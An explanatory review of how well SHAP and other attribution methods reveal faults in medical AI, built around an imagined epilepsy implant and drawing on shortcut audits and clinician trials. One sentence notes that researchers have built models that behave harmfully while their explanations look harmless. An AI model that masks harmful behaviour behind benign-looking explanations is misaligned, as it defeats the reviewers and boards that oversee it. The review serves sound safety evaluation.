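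A surprising chart also needs investigation before anyone rejects the model. *Conditional spatial classification of expert-confirmed interictal epileptiform discharge epochs* describes a tree-based model that sorts epileptic discharges, the brief abnormal waves between seizures, into five groups assigned by experts. Two channels that recorded the heart received 30.9% of the total SHAP attribution, and the highest-ranked feature came from one of them.

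The study does not treat this as evidence of a new biomarker, and it lists other possible reasons, including the patient's identity, sleep and recording conditions. Or the model may have been using the heart channels to subtract heartbeats from the brain channels, which would be harmless and even helpful. SHAP cannot distinguish between these explanations. One useful test would be to train a model on the heart channels alone and try it on new patients. If it did no better than chance, the heart channels would probably be suppressors or matter only in combination with the brain channels. If it did well, the heart signal would be associated with the groups, and the researchers would need to find out why.

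Wilming and colleagues describe how such a case could mislead a doctor. Suppose a blood marker for a disease has a different normal level in men and women, but the disease is equally common in both. A good model adjusts for sex, so sex gets a high score. A doctor who knows that sex is unrelated to the disease may distrust the model, although the adjustment makes it accurate.

A real discovery can also fail the check, because experts can only compare a chart with what they already know. For example, Alagapan and colleagues found a signal of recovery from depression that had no textbook description, so they had to support it with evidence from outside the classifier.

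## Which failure modes can attributions reveal, and which do they miss?

Attribution methods can show that a model relies on something it should ignore, such as a hospital's marker on an X-ray, especially when the marker is easy to see and someone already suspects it. They reveal much less about most other failure modes. SHAP calculates its scores from the model, a recorded input and baseline data, without using the true diagnosis, so the scores cannot show how often the model is wrong. SHAP also does not check the device's electrodes, clock or stimulator, any of which can fail while the model works as designed.

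The table applies this to the imaginary epilepsy implant. A leaked label is a trace of the right answer that is present in the training data but absent when the device is in use. For example, if nurses press a button when they see a seizure, the press may leave a click in the recording, and the model may learn to detect the click.

| Failure mode | What an attribution may show | What it cannot show | A test that would find the fault |
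|---|---|---|---|
| Shortcut or leaked label | A high score for a feature with no medical link to seizures | A shortcut hidden inside a plausible feature | Remove or swap the suspected cue; try the model at new hospitals |
| Artefact from movement or stimulation | High gamma scores in mealtime alarms | Whether the gamma power came from the brain or the jaw | Record chewing, walking and stimulation without seizures, and count the alarms |
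| Drift of electrodes or symptoms | Scores that change from month to month | Whether detection has become worse | Compare alarms with newly marked seizures at regular intervals |
| Poor calibration | Nothing | Whether an alarm score of 0.9 means a 90% chance of a seizure | Compare the scores with how often seizures occur |
| Missed rare events | Which features kept the score low in a missed seizure that someone has already found | That the detector missed a seizure | Test on a collection of rare seizure types |
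| Weak performance in a subgroup | Different patterns of scores in different groups | Which group suffers more errors | Count errors separately for each group |
| Hardware fault | Which inputs the model depends on in normal recordings | What the device does after the fault | Disconnect each input in turn |
| Timing fault | Nothing | The delay between seizure and pulse | Play recordings into the finished device and time the pulses |
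| Feedback from stimulation | High scores for features that stimulation changes | Whether the device is triggering itself | Run the whole loop with stimulation on and off |

### Shortcuts that attributions helped to find

Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, researchers reported models that detected the disease on chest X-rays with high accuracy. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, trained networks in the same way and found that most of the networks' performance came from shortcuts. The training data made this very likely, because the 408 images with COVID-19 came from scientific papers and websites, while the 112,120 without it came from a single US hospital. Any consistent difference between the two sources, such as the lettering on the images, predicted the disease.

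The networks did very well on new images from the same sources but lost half their predictive performance on X-rays from the Valencia region of Spain. Simpler models did no better. The drop remained when the researchers counted a Spanish image as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19.

The researchers then made saliency maps with Expected Gradients, a version of Integrated Gradients that averages over many baseline images. Some maps highlighted the lungs, while others highlighted the diaphragm, the corners of the image, arrows, or the letters that mark the left or right side of the body.

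To check the maps, the researchers swapped the side markers between an X-ray with COVID-19 and one without. The network's predicted odds of COVID-19 fell by a factor of about 280 for the positive image and rose by a factor of about a million for the negative one. When they swapped random patches of the same size 1,000 times, no swap lowered the positive image's odds as much, and only four raised the negative image's odds as much. In another edit, they moved a patient's shoulders to the top corners of the image, where shoulders tended to appear in the positive images, and the odds rose about 700-fold.

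This audit is one of the best examples of attributions contributing to safety, but they helped only after testing had revealed a problem. According to Physics World's *Machine-learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable*, the researchers first saw performance drop on new data and then used saliency maps to locate the shortcuts. The edits confirmed that the markers changed the output. Someone who had started with a few maps might have missed the problem. In an account from the University of Washington's Allen School (2021), Janizek warned that such a system can appear to behave well on a handful of X-rays and that its problems become clear only over many.

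DeGrave and colleagues also point out that testing at new hospitals is not enough, because some shortcuts work everywhere. For example, a network can recognise a patient's sex from an X-ray. If men have the disease more often in both the old data and the new, a network that relies partly on sex will pass the external test. *Confounding variables can degrade generalization performance of radiological deep learning models*, a 2018 paper, notes that a model can even perform better on external data than on internal data. It adds that shortcuts can arise within one hospital, because intensive care and outpatient clinics may use different scanners. An attribution can expose a shortcut that causes no drop in accuracy, and DeGrave and colleagues conclude that explanation methods should be a prerequisite for clinical use.

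An earlier audit of models that recognise objects in photographs found a shortcut before any drop in accuracy. In *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) studied two models that had excellent accuracy on a standard set of 9,963 images. (Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to unrelated cues.) The researchers explained the models' outputs with layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which works backward through a model to divide its output among the pixels.

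For pictures of horses, one model's map highlighted the horse and rider, while the other's highlighted the lower left corner, where about a fifth of the horse pictures had a tag naming their source. When the researchers cut out the tag, the second model's evidence for a horse weakened sharply. When they pasted the tag onto a picture of a Ferrari, that model's answer changed from "car" to "horse".

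The model that relied on the horses themselves also used a shortcut. It recognised aeroplanes partly from the padding added to make images square, because the padding around aeroplanes was usually plain blue. The researchers had inspected maps for all 20 kinds of object by hand without noticing this. They found it only after software sorted the maps into groups with similar patterns and produced an unexpected group for aeroplanes.

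A developer could do the same with the implant by grouping alarms with similar SHAP scores instead of averaging the scores across 1,000 alarms. If 30 alarms depended almost entirely on one electrode, they would form a small group that an engineer could investigate, whereas a global bar chart would hide them.

### When researchers plant the fault themselves

These audits show that attributions can find shortcuts, but not how many they miss. To measure that, researchers build models with a known fault and check whether the explanations reveal it.

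In *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021) used photographs of birds from easily confused species. They reassigned the labels at random, so that nothing in the original pictures could predict them. They then changed the images in one class only, for instance by adding a watermark, blurring a region or shifting its colours. Any model with near-perfect accuracy had to be using the change. The researchers applied five attribution methods to the 70 models, out of 100, that reached more than 95% accuracy.

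SHAP did best of the five methods, but on average it put only 69% of its score on the region the researchers had changed. A perfect method would have put 100% there, and scores scattered at random would have put 40% there, because the regions covered 40% of the image on average. SHAP's performance also depended strongly on the kind of change. It did better on a large watermark than on a small one, although an engineer needs more help with the small one.

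The methods also detected the presence of a watermark better than its absence. A model may output "no" simply because a feature is missing, and the methods struggled to show which part of the input the model had checked for it. Xie and Al-Moubayed's results on deleted words were consistent with this. This is another reason to expect SHAP to explain the implant's false alarms better than its missed seizures.

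Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020), in *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, obtained a more favourable result for attributions on shortcuts. They trained a model on pictures that placed every bird in front of a sky and every dog in front of a bamboo forest. The model classified 97% of test images correctly when they showed only the background. All the attribution methods they tried, including KernelSHAP, put weight on the background. Zhou and colleagues object that a model trained on these pictures can also do well from the animals alone, so nobody knows how much weight the background should have received. The objection is sound, but it casts more doubt on the methods' exact scores than on the finding that they all gave the background some weight.

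The same methods did badly at revealing another common fault, mislabelled training data. Adebayo and colleagues gave 10% of the training images the wrong label and compared maps for those images with maps from a model that had learned the right label. The maps' similarity was between 0.73 and 0.99, on a scale where 1 means identical. If a neurologist had marked some seizures wrongly in the implant's training data, an engineer probably could not find the errors by looking at attributions.

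Some explanations hardly depend on what the model has learned. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) replaced a network's learned weights with random numbers. The plain gradient changed, as it should, but the maps from Guided Backpropagation, a variant that discards negative values on its way through the network, stayed almost the same. With Integrated Gradients, the signs of the scores were scrambled, but the map still looked like the bird in the original image.

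*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) shows that the outcome of a sanity check depends on the images and the task. On redesigned tasks, both the plain gradient and Guided Backpropagation passed. A good or bad result on photographs is therefore weak evidence of how a method will do on brain recordings, and a developer has to repeat the check on the device's own model and data.

### Finding a shortcut that nobody suspects

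In most of these experiments, the researchers knew where the fault was, but a safety board does not. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022), Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues tested whether explanations help someone who does not know which shortcut to look for. They used hand X-rays, knee X-rays and dog photographs, and added a hospital tag, stripes or a blurred background to one class of training images. They counted a model as faulty if adding the same artefact to other images changed its prediction to that class for more than 85% of them.

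The attributions highlighted the tag when the researchers looked at images that contained it. For the hand X-rays, the similarity between the maps and an ideal map showing only the tag was 0.65 to 0.81, depending on the method. The methods did poorly at revealing the blur, even when the researchers knew about it. A fault in a brain signal, such as a slight change in background noise between two recording systems, may resemble the blur more than the tag.

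The highlighted tag was also weaker evidence that the model relied on it than it seemed. When the researchers gave tagged images to models that did not rely on the tag, the maps still resembled the ideal tag map, with a similarity of 0.46 to 0.61. Yang (2019), in *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance*, had already found that some methods tend to attribute too much importance to unimportant features. *Feature salience* (2026) used watermarks and changes in lightness to argue that explanations respond to how much a feature stands out rather than how much it helps with the task. An engineer who sees a highlighted marker should therefore remove it and rerun the model before concluding that the model uses it.

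If nobody suspects the hospital tag, the engineer may look only at images without one, where the attribution maps have no tag to highlight. On such images, maps from the faulty and normal models differed noticeably for three of the four attribution methods. But an engineer usually has only one model, with no second model to compare it against, and can't tell from a slightly unusual map of a hand that the problem is a hospital tag.

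Adebayo and colleagues then asked 200 people whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use, on a scale from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). About half of the participants had trained a machine-learning model.

| Median rating of the faulty model | Not warned about shortcuts | Warned about shortcuts |
|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 4 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad, an attribution method | 3 | 3 |
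| Most influential training images | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV, which tests a concept that the user names | 3 | 2 |

The explanations made people more hesitant, which has some value, but a rating of 3 is not a rejection. Only participants who were warned and used TCAV leaned toward rejecting the model, and TCAV requires the user to name the suspected shortcut in advance. The study used only images and did not include SHAP. The researchers say it is unclear whether the findings carry over to data such as time series.

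*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) reasonably challenges applying this conclusion to every explanation method. It proposes a different way to measure whether a method distinguishes faulty models from normal ones when the shortcut is unknown, and argues that some methods may be effective. But finding a statistical difference between the explanations of two sets of models is easier than it is for an engineer to diagnose a single model correctly. The theorem by Bilodeau and colleagues also rules out a general guarantee that SHAP will identify irrelevant features that affect the output.

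### Shortcuts in brain signals and speech

Attributions are harder to interpret for physiological signals than for photographs. Anyone can see that a tag in a photograph is not part of the horse, but few people can tell from a coloured map of the scalp whether a model is using brain activity or eye movements.

*From Clever Hans to Hypotheses* (2026) applied LRP to EEG foundation models. In a task with a fairly clear answer, finding heartbeats in the EEG, the attributions concentrated at an electrode low on the back of the head each time the researchers trained the network. In another, people imagined moving the left or right hand, and some networks failed to generalise. Their attributions differed sharply from those of the successful networks and pointed to the eyes. The experiment showed cues on the left or right of a screen, so people probably glanced toward them, and the networks could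 have learned to detect the glance.

This result is encouraging for attributions on EEG, and it resembles the COVID-19 audit. The researchers could compare successful networks with unsuccessful ones, and they already knew from poor generalisation that something was wrong. In the same study, they also tried to predict whether people were feeling positive or negative emotions. The attributions were again consistent, but the researchers could not interpret them conclusively. A consistent but unfamiliar pattern could be a discovery, an artefact or a suppressor variable.

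Sometimes a test without attributions is more direct. *All I Hear is Noise* (2026), a study of shortcuts in recordings of patients' speech, cites work by Haynes and colleagues in which some COVID-19 models classified chest X-rays just as well after the researchers covered the lungs, so those models were using something outside the lungs. The implant's developer could blank out the seizures in a set of recordings and train a model to tell these recordings from seizure-free ones. If the model succeeded, the recordings would contain a shortcut, such as the click of the nurse's button or a difference in equipment. The developer could detect the shortcut this way without first guessing what it was.

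*All I Hear is Noise* also notes that researchers have rarely audited clinical speech datasets systematically. So although shortcuts are a well-known problem in medical images, nobody knows how common they are in many other kinds of medical data.

### Errors that leave the scores unchanged

Suppose a neurologist rereads the implant's test recordings and finds twice as many seizures as before, and the detector missed all the additional ones. The detector's measured miss rate rises sharply, but its SHAP scores stay the same because the model, the recordings and the baseline have not changed. SHAP therefore cannot reveal any fault that consists of a mismatch between the model's output and the truth.

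SHAP does not show whether a detector is well calibrated. A detector is well calibrated if seizures occur in about 90% of the seconds that it scores at 0.9, about 60% of those that it scores at 0.6, and so on. If seizures occur in only 60% of the seconds scored at 0.9, the detector is overconfident. For a score of 0.9 and a baseline of 0.1, SHAP divides the difference of 0.8 among the features whether or not the detector is overconfident, so the chart looks the same. For wearable heart monitors, Mamun and colleagues list calibrated outputs among the requirements for avoiding unnecessary interventions. Calibration matters more when a score triggers treatment directly. CLSP-REQA recommends immediate intervention when its confidence reaches 0.8, and if its predictions were overconfident, it would do so on weaker evidence than its designers intended.

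Models can also miss rare events. Mamun and colleagues warn that a model trained mostly on one class can become biased toward it, and nearly all of an epilepsy patient's recorded seconds contain no seizure. SHAP can help explain a missed seizure, but someone must first find it by reading the recording or asking the patient, which already shows that the detector failed. If gamma power had a large negative score at the time of the seizure, the engineer could then investigate why.

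Attributions can at least hint at failures in subgroups. Suppose most patients in the training data had their seizures during sleep, and the detector learned to treat slow sleep waves as a sign of a seizure. Patients who have seizures while awake lack this cue, so the detector may miss their seizures. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) describes this combination of a shortcut that dominates what a model learns and too few training examples from the groups that lack it. Separate SHAP charts for sleeping and waking patients would show that the detector uses slow waves only in the sleeping patients.

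That difference could be harmless, because a good detector may need different signals in different patients. Identical charts would not be reassuring either. If older patients' seizures were weaker, the detector could use the same features in the same way for everyone and still miss more seizures in older patients. To find out whether the detector performs worse for one group, the developer has to count the errors in each group.

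### Drift, delays and feedback

An implant stays in the body for years, during which tissue heals around the electrodes, a lead can shift, and the patient's seizures may change. If the device stores its feature values, an engineer can compute SHAP scores every month and look for changes. For example, if a weighted-sum detector gives gamma power a weight of 2, a slow rise of 0.5 in gamma power raises that feature's SHAP score by 1.

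However, the model has not changed, so the whole rise in the score comes from the rise in gamma power. The engineer could have seen that rise by plotting gamma power. SHAP helps show which drifting features affect the output most and so deserve attention first. But it can't detect a change in how the features relate to seizures. If the patient's seizures started to produce less gamma power while everyday gamma power stayed the same, the detector would begin to miss seizures, but the scores for ordinary days would not change.

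Attribution scores don't reveal timing faults. If the implant's processor falls behind and delivers the pulse two seconds late, the feature values and the alarm score are the same as if the pulse had arrived on time.

Feedback is harder to recognise, because the attributions can be correct at every step. Suppose the implant's resting alarm score is 0.10 and its threshold is 0.50. Each pulse leaves electrical noise in the tissue that raises gamma power enough to add 0.45 to the score one second later. The score reaches 0.55, so the implant fires again and produces more noise. A single false alarm could start a long series of pulses. SHAP would correctly assign the 0.45 to gamma power each time, but it would not show that the device's own pulses had raised the gamma power.

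If the developer computed the scores on recordings made with the stimulator off, the noise would not appear. Running the device in a closed loop, on a bench or with a simulated patient, would expose the problem. A limit on repeated pulses, such as the RNS System's maximum of five bursts per episode, would stop the series even if no one understood its cause.

Treatment can also distort the data from which a model learns. The best-known example in medicine comes from a 1990s project that tried to predict which patients with pneumonia were likely to die, so that hospitals could decide whom to admit. One program learned readable rules, including one that asthma lowers the risk of death. Caruana (2017) explains in slides about the project that doctors considered pneumonia patients who had asthma to be at very high risk and treated them aggressively, often in intensive care. People with asthma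 also tended to seek care sooner. They died less often than other pneumonia patients because of this care. A hospital that used the rule to decide on admission might have sent them home.

The rule was accurate for the data, so testing it on more patients who had received the same care would have confirmed it. To catch the problem, someone had to read the rule and know it was medically absurd. The project also had a neural network, which nobody could read, and Caruana thinks it had probably learned the same thing. SHAP, which did not exist at the time, might have revealed the pattern as a negative score for asthma, although a global bar chart would not have shown the minus sign.

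The rules revealed only part of the problem. AAAS's *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, the abstract of a conference talk, reports that in a later readable model, patients with chest pain or heart disease also appeared to be at lower risk. The rule-based system had learned no rules about either condition, so nobody could have noticed this by reading its rules. The later model was a generalised additive model, which in its simplest form adds up one curve per feature. A doctor can inspect every curve, and an engineer can correct one that is wrong. For such a model, a feature's SHAP score is the height of its curve minus the average height, so SHAP adds little to what the doctor can already see.

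An implant that learns from its own recordings could make the same mistake as the pneumonia models. Suppose a burst of activity usually leads to a seizure, but the implant interrupts the burst almost every time. In the new recordings, a seizure rarely follows the burst. A detector retrained on them could learn to classify the burst as harmless, and the implant would stop treating it.

### Why a suspicious chart is stronger evidence than a clean one

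A suspicious attribution gives the developer something specific to test. A clean one may mean that the model has no shortcut, or that the shortcut is subtle, rare, hidden inside a plausible feature or absent from the recordings. As with a neurologist's approval, the weight of either result depends on how often it occurs in faulty models and how often in sound ones:

$$\frac{P(\text{fault} \mid \text{chart})}{P(\text{no fault} \mid \text{chart})} = \frac{P(\text{fault})}{P(\text{no fault})} \times \frac{P(\text{chart} \mid \text{fault})}{P(\text{chart} \mid \text{no fault})}$$

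In an invented example, 20 out of 100 seizure detectors rely on a serious shortcut. Reviewers find the SHAP chart suspicious for 40% of these faulty detectors and 5% of the sound ones.

| | Suspicious chart | Clean chart |
|---|---|---|
| 20 detectors with a shortcut | 8 | 12 |
| 80 detectors without one | 4 | 76 |

Of the 12 detectors with a suspicious chart, 8 have a shortcut, so a suspicious chart raises the probability of a shortcut from 20% to 67%, which is enough to justify an investigation. Of the 88 with a clean chart, 12 have a shortcut, so a clean chart lowers the probability only from 20% to 14%. In the formula, a suspicious chart multiplies the odds of a shortcut by 8 (0.40 / 0.05), while a clean one multiplies them by about 0.63 (0.60 / 0.95).

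A suspicious chart does not prove that a detector has a shortcut. If reviewers also found the charts of 25% of the good detectors suspicious, perhaps because the method highlights anything that stands out, then only 8 of the 28 detectors with suspicious charts (29%) would have a shortcut. Rejecting all 28 would discard 20 good detectors.

An attribution chart looks the same with or without a timing fault, so a clean chart is no evidence that the fault is absent. Researchers have also built models that behave harmfully but whose explanations look harmless, so a board that depends on the developer's own charts should give them less weight.

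A chart that shows no fault is more informative if the developer has measured how often the explanation method reveals known faults. Zhou and colleagues recommend a "dry run", in which developers first train models that must use a known feature and check that the planned explanation method highlights it. For the implant, developers could use the test suggested for neurologists and include charts from deliberately contaminated detectors. This would serve the same purpose if the neurologists did not know which faults to expect.

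If the reviewers caught 90% of the planted shortcuts and wrongly flagged 5% of the detectors without shortcuts, a clean chart would lower the probability of a shortcut from 20% to about 3%. That figure would apply only to shortcuts like the planted ones. The same review would not catch a detector that fires two seconds late.

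## Do explanations help clinicians catch a device's mistakes?

In most experiments so far, explanations have not helped clinicians notice when a model's advice is wrong. Clinicians often like having explanations, and some trials found better decisions on average. But the gains seem to come mainly from clinicians following good advice more often, rather than from rejecting bad advice, which is what a safeguard has to help them do.

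In theory, a clinician who sees an explanation with each recommendation can spot bad reasoning and overrule it. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has called on developers to make a model's logic visible for this purpose, although it warns that explanations can mislead. The safeguard works only if the explanation shows the fault and the clinician recognises it and then makes a better decision without the model.

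### A trial with deliberately biased models

*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) tested this on 457 physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. The clinicians read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, including symptoms, laboratory results and a chest X-ray. They judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was a cause.

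Two cases had no model predictions and served as a baseline. Six others included predictions, three from models trained to be reasonably accurate and three from models trained to be biased. The researchers randomly assigned 231 clinicians to see the predictions alone and 226 to see them with a saliency map, a heatmap laid over the X-ray.

The biases were crude. According to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, one model predicted a high likelihood of pneumonia for patients aged 80 or over, and its heatmaps highlighted signs of age such as low bone density. In Axios' *AI guardrails can fall short in health care* (2023), Michael Sjoding, one of the researchers, described another model that associated excess weight with heart failure and whose heatmaps highlighted body fat.

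| What clinicians saw | Accuracy | Change from baseline, in points (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|
| No model | 73.0% | |
| Accurate model | 75.9% | +2.9 (0.5 to 5.2) |
| Accurate model with heatmaps | 77.4% | +4.4 (2.0 to 6.9) |
| Biased model | 61.7% | −11.3 (−15.5 to −7.2) |
| Biased model with heatmaps | 63.9% | −9.1 (−13.2 to −4.9) |

With a biased model, clinicians in the trial were 2.3 percentage points more accurate when they saw heatmaps (confidence interval −2.7 to 7.2), so a modest benefit is possible. But even a gain of 7.2 points would have left their accuracy at about 69%, lower than with no model.

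This is strong evidence against heatmaps as a safeguard, because many clinicians followed the model's advice even though the heatmaps showed the fault. They highlighted bones or fat when the model should have been using the lungs and heart. Jabbour commented that a clinician has to understand both the explanation and what it is communicating.

The evidence against SHAP is less direct. A bar labelled "age" is easier to interpret than a bright patch over the spine, so a SHAP chart might have revealed the first bias to more people. Each clinician also saw only three biased predictions, in a survey without real patients, so they had little chance to learn that a model was unreliable.

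### Trials with brain recordings and other clinical data

*Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (Kraft, Theissler and colleagues, 2025) describes the trial closest to neurotechnology. Eight professional scorers marked arousals, which are brief disruptions of sleep visible in the EEG, with help from a neural network that suggested where the arousals began. One version showed the scorers only these suggestions, while the transparent version also showed DeepLIFT attributions, a bar chart of the most influential channels, the network's confidence and its decision threshold.

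When the scorers used the network to check marks they had already made, their median performance was about 30% better with the transparent version than with the other version. Kraft and colleagues measured performance against labels from the clinical dataset that had trained the network, so scorers could move closer to those labels just by accepting more of its suggestions. Everyone also used the transparent version on one patient's recording and the other version on a different patient's, so differences between the recordings may explain part of the gain.

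The researchers also built a consensus from the scorers' unaided marks and the clinic's labels. Measured against it, the scorers did no better overall with the network's help. The average scorer found about 64 of the 76 arousals instead of 51, but wrongly marked about 90 places instead of 56, which is nearly three new errors for each additional arousal found. The consensus somewhat favours unaided scoring, because each scorer's unaided marks helped to form it. Still, Kraft and colleagues conclude that the scorers could not reliably distinguish correct suggestions from incorrect ones. The transparent version led scorers to add more marks than the other version did, although it also led more of them to delete some of their own.

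The scorers had reason to question the bar chart, because its tallest bars were for abdominal breathing movements, pulse, and chest breathing movements, while the scoring guidelines require an arousal to be visible in the EEG. This ranking may be reasonable, since disturbed breathing often causes arousals. It may also be partly an artefact of the random-noise baseline, which the researchers acknowledge could distort the scores of some channels. Seven of the eight scorers were willing to adopt the system with at most minor changes.

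Other recent trials also found small or uncertain effects. In *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*, Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues (2025) asked nine sonographers and an obstetric registrar to estimate the age of a fetus from ultrasound images. A model's estimates reduced their average error from 23.5 to 15.7 days. Explanations, which compared parts of the image with parts of earlier scans, reduced it further to 14.3 days, but this difference could easily be due to chance. Some participants did worse with explanations than without, and nothing known about them beforehand predicted who would. Participants' average confidence still rose slightly. The model's error was only 9.4 days, so anything that made participants rely on it more would probably have reduced their error.

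*Augmenting Clinical Decision-Making with an Interactive and Interpretable AI Copilot* (2026) tested a tool that displays a patient's risk over time and the importance of each feature. Accuracy was 10% higher with the tool, but the comparison included only eight clinicians and the difference was far from statistically significant. The study also compared the whole tool with no tool, so it could not isolate the effect of the explanations.

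In a pilot study for the UK's medicines regulator, *Integrating Explainable AI in Medical Devices* (Alattal, Khoshravan Azar and colleagues, 2025), eight clinicians saw ten synthetic patients, first without the model and then with its prediction and a LIME explanation. The researchers report that trust and diagnostic accuracy rose, but they also name over-reliance as a safety concern. Nobody saw the prediction without the explanation, so this study also cannot show whether the prediction or the explanation made the difference.

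### Why average accuracy is a poor test of a safeguard

In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), written explanations raised how often people followed correct advice, from 69.9% to 74.6%. When the advice was wrong, people overruled it 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference that may be due to chance. The researchers caution that their results do not show explanations helped people tell good advice from bad.

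If both differences were real, explanations would raise the share of correct decisions by 3.3 percentage points for a device whose advice is right 80% of the time (0.8 × 4.7 − 0.2 × 2.3). If a fault reduced that to 20%, explanations would lower the share of correct decisions by 0.9 points (0.2 × 4.7 − 0.8 × 2.3). A trial of the working device would therefore show the benefit but not the slight harm after a fault. Jabbour and colleagues avoided this problem by testing accurate and biased models separately.

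### Automation bias and information overload

Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated recommendation and ignore information that contradicts it. Researchers first described it in aviation, according to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of how AI affects clinical reasoning. The review describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust in the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

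| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the very experienced radiologists got more than half of these mammograms wrong. The exact figures may not carry over to a real product.

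An explanation can strengthen automation bias by giving the clinician a reason to agree. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) studied 46 physicians who answered clinical questions alone and then with a language model. When the model was right and the physician had been wrong, physicians adopted its answer 34% of the time if it had no supporting citation and 77% of the time if it had one. When the model was wrong and the physician had been right, physicians kept their own answer 92% of the time if the model's answer had no citation and 35% of the time if it had one. Answers with citations may have differed from the others in other ways, and a citation is not a SHAP chart, but the pattern is worrying for any display meant to justify a prediction.

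A convincing explanation can accompany a wrong prediction even when nobody has tried to mislead. In Alattal and colleagues' workshops, a neural network classified a low-risk patient as at high risk of a heart attack, with 97% confidence. LIME attributed the prediction to age over 75, atrial fibrillation, kidney disease, a past stroke and body weight. The expert group considered these reasons clinically valid, so a clinician who checked them against medical knowledge would have had no reason to reject the prediction.

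Explanations can also overload clinicians with information, taking time and attention they could otherwise spend on the patient's own data. In the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Trust and accuracy*, the computer scientist Marzyeh Ghassemi points to a study in which people caught fewer obvious errors when they could see a model's formula. The clinicians in Alattal and colleagues' workshops said that LIME charts would take them a long time to interpret, although the data scientists had found the charts simple.

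The two problems can reinforce each other. According to *MDEF-AI*, a framework for evaluating clinical AI, a heavy mental load makes people rely more on a model's output. *AI interventions as hypothesis cues* says that under time pressure, an explanation can anchor people to the model's framing of the problem and make errors harder to detect.

Clinicians may not consult the explanation when they need it most. In *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI* (2024), Nagendran, Festor and colleagues recorded where 19 intensive-care physicians looked during simulated cases. The physicians looked longer at unsafe recommendations than at safe ones, so they may have sensed a problem. But they paid no more attention to the explanations in the unsafe cases. Their ratings of how useful the explanations were did not correlate with how much they looked at them.

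### When explanations do help

Explanations work better when they make a mistake obvious. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022), people solved mazes with help from an AI that sometimes plotted a path through a wall. The more clearly the explanation showed the crossing, the less often people accepted the wrong answer. *Co-Defining Transparency for Clinical AI* (2026) says more generally that explanations reduce over-reliance when they make checking easier than blind acceptance.

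Anyone can see at a glance whether a path through a maze crosses a wall. It is harder to check a SHAP chart that shows a high score for gamma power in the epilepsy implant, because a neurologist has to find out whether the signal came from the brain or the jaw muscles, which may require a new recording. A high score for an electrode that the clinician knows is broken would be much easier to act on.

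*Fool Me Once?* (2024) compared written explanations with heatmaps in a large study with clinical experts. Written explanations alone led to severe over-reliance, though they could help when combined with heatmaps. Explanations were most useful when correct advice came with a correct explanation and wrong advice came with a visibly poor one. SHAP can't guarantee this, because it calculates its scores without using any information about whether the prediction is right.

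There is some direct evidence that explanations improve clinical decisions. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a review of 57 studies, describes one that deliberately varied whether the recommendations were correct. Explanations improved clinicians' overall performance at agreeing with correct recommendations and rejecting incorrect ones, which conflicts with the pattern in Jabbour and colleagues' trial. However, the review lists the varied-recommendation study among three that sometimes linked reliance on the model to over-reliance, automation bias or confirmation bias.

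Whether users catch a device's mistakes also depends on their expertise and on when they see its output. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) describes skin-disease experiments by Xu and colleagues in which explanations increased automation bias among lay people, while experienced physicians better resisted wrong advice. *AI interventions as hypothesis cues* notes that asking people to make their own judgment before they see the model's can reduce over-reliance. But the sleep scorers made their own marks first and still accepted many false suggestions.

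### What clinicians ask for

Explanations look much better in surveys than in these trials. In *How Best to Explain Machine Learning Models to Clinicians* (Brown, Oguss and colleagues, 2026), 39 nurses and physicians saw three kinds of explanation for a model that predicts whether a hospital patient will deteriorate. Attributions, calculated with Integrated Gradients, had the largest positive effects on trust and understanding. However, all five patients were high-risk and the model had correctly flagged each one, so the participants had no wrong prediction to reject.

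In a survey reported in *Lightweight and interpretable edge intelligence AI with intrusion detection*, 11 of 12 cardiologists agreed that a SHAP-based report increased their trust in a model that classifies heartbeats. Higher trust improves safety only if it is warranted. The survey did not test that, yet the paper calls the survey's results a strong validation of its approach. In *Clinical and Behavioral Determinants of Type 2 Diabetes Remission After Bariatric Surgery*, five clinicians also rated SHAP charts well, but the paper warns against treating this as evidence of clinical benefit.

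Clinicians who work with closed-loop neurotechnology seem less interested in attributions. Schopp and colleagues (2025) interviewed 13 neurologists, five neurosurgeons and two psychiatrists in Germany and Switzerland.

| What the clinicians said | Number out of 20 |
|---|---|
| Their strongest concerns were about the system's output, such as its safety and benefit to patients | 11 |
| Charts and summary statistics would help them understand the training data | 9 |
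| Details such as the type of algorithm or number of layers had little value for them | 9 |
| The system needs clearly defined safety limits | 7 |
| They doubted that training data could cover the full range of symptoms | 4 |
| They wanted feature importance, "what-if" examples or similar tools (raised without prompting) | 3 |

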